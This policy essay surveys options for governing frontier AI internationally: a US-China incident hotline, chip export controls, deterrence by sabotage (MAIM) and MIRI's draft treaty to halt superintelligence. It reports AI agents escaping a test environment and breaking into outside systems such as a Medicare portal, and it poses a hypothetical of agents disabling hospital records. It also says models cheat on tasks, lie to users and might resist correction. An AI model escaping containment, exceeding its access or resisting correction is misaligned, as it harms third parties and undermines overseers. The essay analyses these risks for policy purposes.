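Commentators usually compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link. It carried typed text, not speech, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting.

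The 1963 hotline agreement did not oblige either side to report anything. It could work without such a duty because, as The Tribune points out, both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. No such shared understanding exists for AI. In 1971, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline without a similar promise, which they need more than the Cold War rivals did.

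Yang objects to the hotline comparison for a different reason. A handful of states hold nuclear weapons in known places, under chains of command, but most AI risk is not contained in this way. Yang would treat AI risk like a pathogen and build an early-warning system. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind 196 parties, provide such a system for disease.

Under the Regulations each country keeps a contact office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a worrying outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it against four questions:

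- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox, require notification in every case. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

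This design handles the problem of definition well, because countries did not have to list every dangerous disease in advance. An AI version could ask whether a system acted outside its permitted environment, whether it is still running, whether it could reach computers in the other country, and whether the other government could mistake it for an attack. If the answer to any two were yes, the government would call its counterpart. Officials would still argue about borderline cases, but they would judge them by the same four questions.

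The Regulations are weaker at securing honest reporting. The WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the local health commission's website, not a formal notification. It asked Beijing for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. Reporting promptly can also hurt the country that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. An AI company that reported an escape might similarly lose customers abroad, which would give its government a reason to delay reporting.

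### A test case

Suppose an American company is testing cyber agents on a Friday evening. Some of them escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and use stolen passwords to enter the servers of a hospital group in Chengdu. On Saturday the hospitals lose access to patient records. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses that moves faster than human hackers could, and Beijing has to consider whether this is an attack.

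A good warning would arrive on Friday night. It would list the addresses and accounts the agents are using and give the hour when the company will shut them down. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own logs. If the traffic stopped on time, the claim of an accident would be more believable, though not proven, since a deliberate attacker could also stop on schedule.

Several things could prevent that message from being sent. The company's staff might misjudge the first alert, as OpenAI's did in June when they let the evaluation continue. Even if they recognised the danger, they might have no duty to tell anyone in Washington that night. A test based on harm would not require a report until the hospitals failed, whereas one based on access would require it on Friday.

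American officials might also hesitate to describe the software flaw the agents had used, because Chinese hackers could exploit it elsewhere. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could agree beforehand that a warning will contain only what the victim needs to block the agents.

Liu Chong, a scholar at the same Beijing institute as Li, has proposed graded levels of risk and response in place of a fixed red line. In the Chengdu case, engineers might exchange data on Friday at the lowest level, and ministers might speak on Saturday once the hospitals had failed. Presidents would join only if the agents approached something like nuclear command systems, a situation in which Sisson also wants leaders to talk quickly. Governments can use the lower levels often and without embarrassment, because a call at those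 levels doesn't amount to admitting that something terrible has happened, as every call would under a single red line.

The government responsible for an incident can rate it too low on a graded scale. Basing grades on facts that the other side can check, such as how many networks the agents entered, would make this harder. Red lines, unlike grades, mark conduct that neither side will accept. Li wants the two countries to draw red lines around high-risk conduct alongside a system for warnings and incident reports. Red lines and grades are compatible if the red lines limit what governments and companies may do and the grades determine how officials respond to incidents.

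### Objections and replies

Most of the countries that AI accidents could harm have no access to the line. The Tribune calls the arrangement a "duopoly's switchboard" and warns that a dialogue about stability between two powers could become an effort to set rules for everyone. If the hospitals in the test case were in Nairobi, neither Washington nor Beijing would have promised to call Kenya. Australia, which received a late warning about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal, is also outside the arrangement.

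Supporters can reply that other states joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons after two rivals had settled most of its text. China also says it does not want the bilateral channel to replace wider rules. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the channel could serve as a framework for global governance, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel, Sputnik reports.

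The reply is more convincing for warnings than for rules. Other countries lose nothing when two governments warn each other, and the two could easily agree to send the warning to any other country affected. But if they also decided which models are too dangerous to publish, countries that depend on those models would be subject to limits they had no part in setting. The Tribune therefore argues that India should use its leverage now, before the two powers settle what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold".

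Another criticism is that the two governments have agreed to talk but not to limit anything. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. Greer kept advanced chips out of the talks, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

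Defenders of the talks can answer that the 1963 hotline also set no limits on weapons, yet Washington, Moscow and London signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later, and the missile caps followed in 1972. However, the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened the American and Soviet governments, and that probably did more than the hotline to produce the test ban. The 2024 Geneva meeting is a more recent precedent, and no second round followed for at least two years.

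One sign of movement beyond warnings came on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. Any limit on capability would need tests that both governments trust, so such an exchange would be useful groundwork even if neither side intends a limit now. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

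The most practical worry about a crisis line is that nobody will answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart. A government that suspects an attack may see an early call as an attempt to buy time, and a line that depends on Bessent and He could lapse when either leaves office. Johnson's message in 1967 shows that a channel can work during a war, but by then operators had been testing the link every hour for almost four years. The closest equivalent for AI would be a weekly exchange of minor incident reports between engineers on both sides. The engineers would then know each other before a serious incident, and would notice quickly if the other side stopped responding.

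## The case for an order resting on American leadership or on deterrence

Some people doubt that rival states would keep a promise to hold back on AI, even with good inspections. They would base international order on power instead, in one of two ways. Supporters of American leadership want the United States to stay ahead, deny rivals the means of catching up and set terms with its allies. Supporters of deterrence think that no great power will let another gain a decisive lead, and that the threat of sabotage will stop any state that tries. The Trump administration therefore wants a lead close to the kind that deterrence theorists would expect China to attack.

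### Why Washington rejects global regulation

Kratsios (2026) gave the administration's fullest argument against global rules in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said governance should be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He called centralisation a danger in itself, since controls adopted in the name of safety make it easier to use AI for tyranny. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a technology that the world left unrealised for decades.

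Trump gave a simpler reason after the Washington summit in September, when he said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because "we're leading by a lot", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general, "wins".

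Local regulation works badly against harms from abroad, such as the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes the same objection, using the example of a pandemic that someone abroad engineers with AI's help. The worry about established companies is stronger, because small firms find compliance harder to afford, although a rule that applied only above a high compute threshold would exempt them. Trump's reason would still stand if all of Kratsios's were answered, and it is likely to weaken only if the American lead shrinks.

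The administration objects to frameworks from international governing bodies, but it accepts some cooperation. It endorsed the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding summit statement that China and the EU also signed, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, sees "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on some issues, and that talks with allies about certain national security threats continue.

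### How the chip controls work

Washington's main tool for staying ahead is control over chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best AI chips, but American companies design them and the factories use American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers such chips even if they have never been in the United States. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has used its powers to keep the most advanced chips from China.

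The United States treats somewhat older chips differently. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The following month BIS began reviewing H200 licence applications case by case. Regulators compare chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this figure at about 15,800 for the H200, 36,000 for the newer B200 and 54,000 for the B300. A Chinese buyer of H200s would need more than twice as many chips, and more electricity, to match a competitor using B200s.

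Supporters of these sales argue that they earn money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Trump called selling the less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Opponents argue that a company with enough H200s can still train a very capable model.

Chinese companies could also rent the best chips abroad. In the early 2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule that narrows three routes around the controls:

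- **Renting.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit covers companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes.
- **Diversion.** Advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports.
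- **Foreign factories.** Chinese chip designers face stricter checks when they order advanced chips from manufacturers abroad.

The limit on renting is low: 758 H200s, while a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. At 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, those 758 chips would need slightly more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

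Sellers have to do much of the checking. A chip supplier must obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide them, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Washington has gained this influence over data centres in Malaysia without a treaty, because their owners will want more American chips.

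Kratsios wants governance to be local, but this rule reaches data centres in every other country. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. As worded, the rule doesn't cover computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres inside the United States. It may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that computing services fell outside its regulations, and supported a bill to extend its powers to them.

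Trade diplomacy has affected enforcement too. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Mint reports that in November 2026 Bessent was still criticising Commerce for not putting the company on a trade blacklist. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Allies have less reason to police their own ports strictly if Washington relaxes its controls whenever relations with China improve.

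### Terms for allies

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to keep the United States the leader in AI and make it "the global partner of choice", according to Kratsios (2025) in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*. Since then the administration has announced loans, technical volunteers and support for local technology companies in countries that buy American AI systems. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg calls the goal "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should contribute to new breakthroughs rather than try to build every part of the technology itself.

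The United States launched Pax Silica, the coalition built around this offer, in December 2025 to secure the supply of silicon and minerals for chips, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. It had 24 members by late June 2026, as IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports, and its projects included $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama. On 15 November ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

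The declaration, which is not a treaty, calls the protection of sensitive technologies a shared endeavour and supports cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules on them. One of its five proposed working groups would deal with the security and resilience of AI. The others would cover AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and policies that favour innovation.

Singapore shows how awkward these terms can be. It signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control in September and the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day BIS named it one of five countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. Australia and the United Arab Emirates also signed both texts, so joining the American coalition has not stopped governments from exploring an international institution. These three countries have so far avoided picking sides, though Fu Cong, China's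 ambassador to the UN, complained that "exclusive small circles" force countries to do so.

Partners also have to trust that Washington will let them keep using what they buy. Kratsios told his audience in New Delhi that American companies would build AI infrastructure and that "it's yours". But National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need new permission for chips it has already installed if it changes whom it serves. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave partners another reason to worry.

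The United States, in turn, depends on its partners. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among the ten signatories. Members of Congress have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Those restrictions would be much weaker if either country refused.

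### Chips in return for safety rules

Some who want the United States and its allies to lead in AI would use that lead to spread safety rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a step toward making access to chips conditional. Eighteen allies could buy unlimited chips, China and other embargoed countries could expect to be refused, and most other countries could by default buy up to 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H200s. A country could receive up to twice as much if it made security commitments that satisfied Washington, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). These commitments concerned national security, not how safely the buyer developed its models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Kratsios objected that the rule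 had put partners such as India in a second tier.

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar of AI, had gone further in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title recalls Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA. Members of the coalition he proposes would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and using controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them.

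Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a more formal version of a similar idea in 2025. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

Unlike the Call for Control, these proposals include a penalty for staying outside. They can start without China's consent. A country that broke the rules would keep its existing chips but fall behind within a few years as better ones came out. Much of the administrative machinery already exists, since BIS could attach safety conditions to the licences it issues.

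The main obstacle is that the United States would have to accept the rules it asked others to follow. O'Keefe's coalition begins with domestic regulation, and Belfield's would let an international agency judge that regulation. Kratsios's rejection of global governance rules out such outside judgment for now. If Washington exempted its own companies, other countries could fairly describe the arrangement as a way to protect American market share. Both plans also work only as long as buyers can't get good enough chips elsewhere.

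### Can the lead last, and would it make AI safer?

Critics of chip controls have long argued that they push China to build its own industry. In November 2026 Bessent attributed a "paucity" of Chinese orders for H200s to China's efforts to develop competing chips. His explanation fits the objection, although Beijing may also have pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. Defenders can answer that China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, before the 2022 controls, and that restrictions on manufacturing equipment slow its progress. The controls have probably made an existing effort more urgent.

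China can also restrict materials that American industry needs. On 17 November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the new rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended the suspension of its export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The previous suspension lasted a year, but this one ends on 27 January 2027. Beijing can therefore reimpose the controls soon after 10 January, when the wider trade truce comes up for renewal, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

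A lead of a few months might be too short to settle rules meant to last for decades. Supporters of American leadership reply that the lead could grow if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, because the country with more computing power could run more of these systems.

An American lead does not by itself prevent an accident in an American laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face in July came from a leading American company. A leader can in principle slow down and test more carefully, which a company with a rival close behind may not feel able to do. Kratsios told the Security Council that the government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing and set up clearinghouses for fixing software flaws. Six companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord.

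However, nothing obliges the leader to use its advantage this way. Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reports that Kratsios said at the same meeting that there was no reason to pause development. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump had promised the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth". The safety argument for leadership is much stronger for a government that intends to use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

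Another danger, according to Nonzero, is that the closer one country gets to superintelligence, as the researchers define it, the more incentive the second-place country has to cripple the leader's project by any means.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made that incentive the basis of a theory of order in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their term, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The argument has four steps:

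1. A state makes a bid for dominance, for example with a huge project in which AI systems improve AI with little human help.
2. Rivals detect the project and see a threat in either outcome. If the state keeps control of the result, it can dictate terms to them. If it loses control, they may suffer along with everyone else.
3. Rivals threaten to disable the project. They can begin with spying and secretly corrupt a training run, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply. Their last resort is to bomb it.
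4. The state expects to lose the project, so it gives up the bid or never starts.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the strategic situation fairly well, because large data centres are easy to find and damage. They therefore oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, which China would notice and try to stop. They support keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and rogue states. They partly agree with supporters of American leadership on export controls, but do not expect China to tolerate a decisive American victory.

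The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, while MAIM mainly threatens to make a project fail. The sabotage therefore has to be likely to work. Suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100, a failed attempt at −10, and not trying at 0. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the attempt is still worth 45 on average. Sabotage would have to succeed more than ten times in eleven to make not trying the better choice. Rivals could make failure worse by threatening sanctions or war, but a threat of war brings back the danger of escalation.

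### What the threat needs in order to work

Deterrence requires rivals to detect a bid for AI dominance in time to respond. Satellites can spot a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to do automated research. They may not detect a better training method at all. Spies can provide some of the missing information. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends more transparency between rivals, including inspections by AI systems that would keep commercial secrets hidden. Deterrence would then depend partly on inspections, as a treaty would.

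Governments also need a shared idea of what would provoke sabotage. If a company doubles its computing power every year, there may be no clear point at which it begins a bid for dominance. Its government could sincerely see ordinary growth where a rival saw such a bid. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI research that proceeds without human direction. But that research would happen inside laboratories, where rivals have the most trouble observing it.

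The threatened state must also know who damaged its project and why. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. It worked partly because the plant's engineers did not know what was causing the failures. Such secrecy weakens deterrence, since a government that blames a failed training run on a software bug will start again. Governments could also mistake an accident for sabotage. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help clear up such mistakes, which makes it useful even to people who put no faith in a treaty.

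Finally, both sides have to keep sabotage from turning into war. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building large AI data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A nuclear-armed state might still treat a missile strike on its territory as the start of a war.

Past decisions about attacking rivals' nuclear programmes give MAIM only limited support. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and Iraq went on to pursue a larger programme in secret. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. Supporters can reply that superintelligence would threaten rivals far more than a first Chinese bomb threatened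 the United States. That may be true, but leaders would have to believe it early enough to act.

Even a credible threat of sabotage would not prevent most accidents. The failure in OpenAI's July evaluation, for example, would not have looked to any rival like a bid for dominance. Fear of sabotage could make accidents more likely if it drove developers to hidden sites with less outside scrutiny. Supporters of deterrence answer that it would slow the race and leave more time for safety research, and that rivals would have reason to stop a project they thought its owner could not control. Deterrence might prevent the most dangerous projects, but domestic regulators would still have to deal with failures like the one in July.

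## The case for a treaty that halts or slows the most advanced AI

Supporters of American leadership and supporters of deterrence both worry about which state will build superintelligence first. People who want a treaty to stop its development think this matters much less, because they expect whoever builds it to lose control of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

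### Why stop, and why together

The argument starts with how developers make AI models. An automated process, rather than an engineer, sets a model's behaviour by adjusting up to trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well. Nobody can reliably tell from those weights how the model will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues note that developers already fail at easier problems than controlling a superintelligence. Users can get round a model's restrictions with carefully worded prompts, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Developers can correct such faults in current models after they appear, but a superintelligence might prevent them from correcting its own.

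They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify stopping, and don't claim that extinction is certain. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures are only opinions, and July's break-in at Hugging Face supports the premise only if the UN panel's more serious reading is right.

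Because of competition, a cautious state that stopped alone would lose its lead and face the same danger slightly later. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

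They conclude that states must stop together and not restart until they can proceed safely. Before restarting, they would want researchers to have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. All this could take decades.

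The conclusion also depends on the claim that enforcing a halt would be less dangerous than not having one. Most of the draft agreement is meant to make that claim plausible.

### What states would have to ban

MIRI's proposal exists in two versions. The other is If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both versions use the same limits:

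- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** states ban new training runs.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP:** states ban further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- **From 10²² FLOP up to these limits:** developers report a run in advance, and inspectors may monitor it or order a pause.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers may train freely.
- **Above 16 H100-equivalents:** owners keep AI chips in registered facilities under monitoring.

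The ban on new training runs begins at a tenth of the compute level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, including more powerful ones, but developers could not train their successors. The lower limit on further training is meant for open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models, but improving them substantially would take large amounts of compute.

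The H100 is an Nvidia chip with the same processing performance as the H200. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything, but a company would reach the limit quickly. The sixteen-chip limit equals about 253,000 TPP, the unit used in US export law. That is roughly 1/47 of the amount that triggers the November 2026 American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

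The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner just below the registration limit could therefore train a small model unobserved, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

States would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities if necessary, and send the agency a register. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they couldn't tell whether a cluster was doing forbidden work, its operator would have to switch it off. However, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

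Limits on compute would soon become ineffective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A developer could then use about 1.2×10²² FLOP to achieve what once took 10²⁴, and would barely reach the level at which monitoring begins. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a roughly sevenfold saving by itself.

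The draft agreement therefore restricts research into more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, into training spread across unmonitored sites, and into better AI chips. The agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring, or prohibited, meaning nobody could fund, teach or publish it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This oversight would be intrusive but feasible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers.

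The versions differ in how much science they would stop. The November 2025 agreement explicitly allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general capabilities. The treaty on the book's website would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI "development, deployment, or use", and research into forms of AI other than machine learning. It could restrict a method that made an existing medical chatbot cheaper to run.

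The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a partial American precedent. It makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech, and the AI restrictions would affect a much larger commercial field.

### Who would be in charge

The treaty on the book's website would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. All member states would sit in a Conference of the Parties, where each would have one vote on policy and the budget. An Executive Council of 15 states would approve inspections and supervise the staff. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would track chips, inspect data centres and classify research. The November agreement has no such conference, only a council and a technical body:

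| Power | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the council | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Approving a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| Approving a monitored training run | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as consent unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors on site, in writing |
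| Amending the treaty | Any member state can block a change | The council decides alone |

In the November version, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of their own territory, so they would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites. On the 15-seat council, other members could outvote them. This would make inspections stronger but give both governments a good reason to stay out, and the Trump administration already rejects much weaker forms of global governance. The two-country council is more realistic, but other states would be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could rewrite without them.

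Either version would let the Director-General tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power would help keep the thresholds from going out of date, a problem for any AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

### Outsiders, violators and the use of force

Access to chips would be an incentive to join, since non-members normally could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. Non-members could still rent computing time in member countries under the agency's monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this too. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Taiwan, the main producer of these chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does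 with the IAEA.

If one member suspected another of cheating, the response could escalate in stages:

1. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The council can order a challenge inspection. The state must open the site within 24 hours, but need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.
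4. As a last resort, members can sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force.

In an emergency, a government could attack without going through the earlier stages. It would need "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence, but no vote beforehand. It would have to publicly explain its choice of targets, stop once the threat was over and submit to a review by the council afterward. Members would promise not to retaliate, and the attacker could not annex territory or use the operation to overthrow a government. The same rules would apply to attacks on countries that had never joined.

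The legal basis for force is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack. Members can't fix this by agreeing among themselves, because the Charter takes precedence over other treaties and a non-member would not have consented. Security Council authorisation would be much safer legally, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

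### From a declaration to a ban

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign such an agreement today, and describe a possible route to it in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a declaration. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs.
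3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking how data centres use their chips.
4. The full agreement takes effect and expands to other countries.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Washington and Beijing have agreed to the incident channel, which is part of the second stage, but they have not completed the first stage and have not promised to report training runs. The annotations on the book's website also advise against starting with smaller steps, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. A government that accepts MIRI's assessment of the danger could still be unsure which version of MIRI's advice to follow.

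### Slowing instead of stopping

Many people inside AI companies want something milder. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, later put the number of signatures at about 1,337.

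The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Reuters reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

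The letter's signatories want governments to have a way of slowing AI if they later decide to, but the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. It also doesn't specify how fast is too fast, who would decide or what would happen to a country that refused, and this vagueness made it easy to sign. The 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. That statement drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but few of the signatories had any direct control over frontier development.

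The day after the employees' letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. He added that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some politicians wanted the companies to begin without waiting for a treaty. In a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they urged laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify, in addition to government action.

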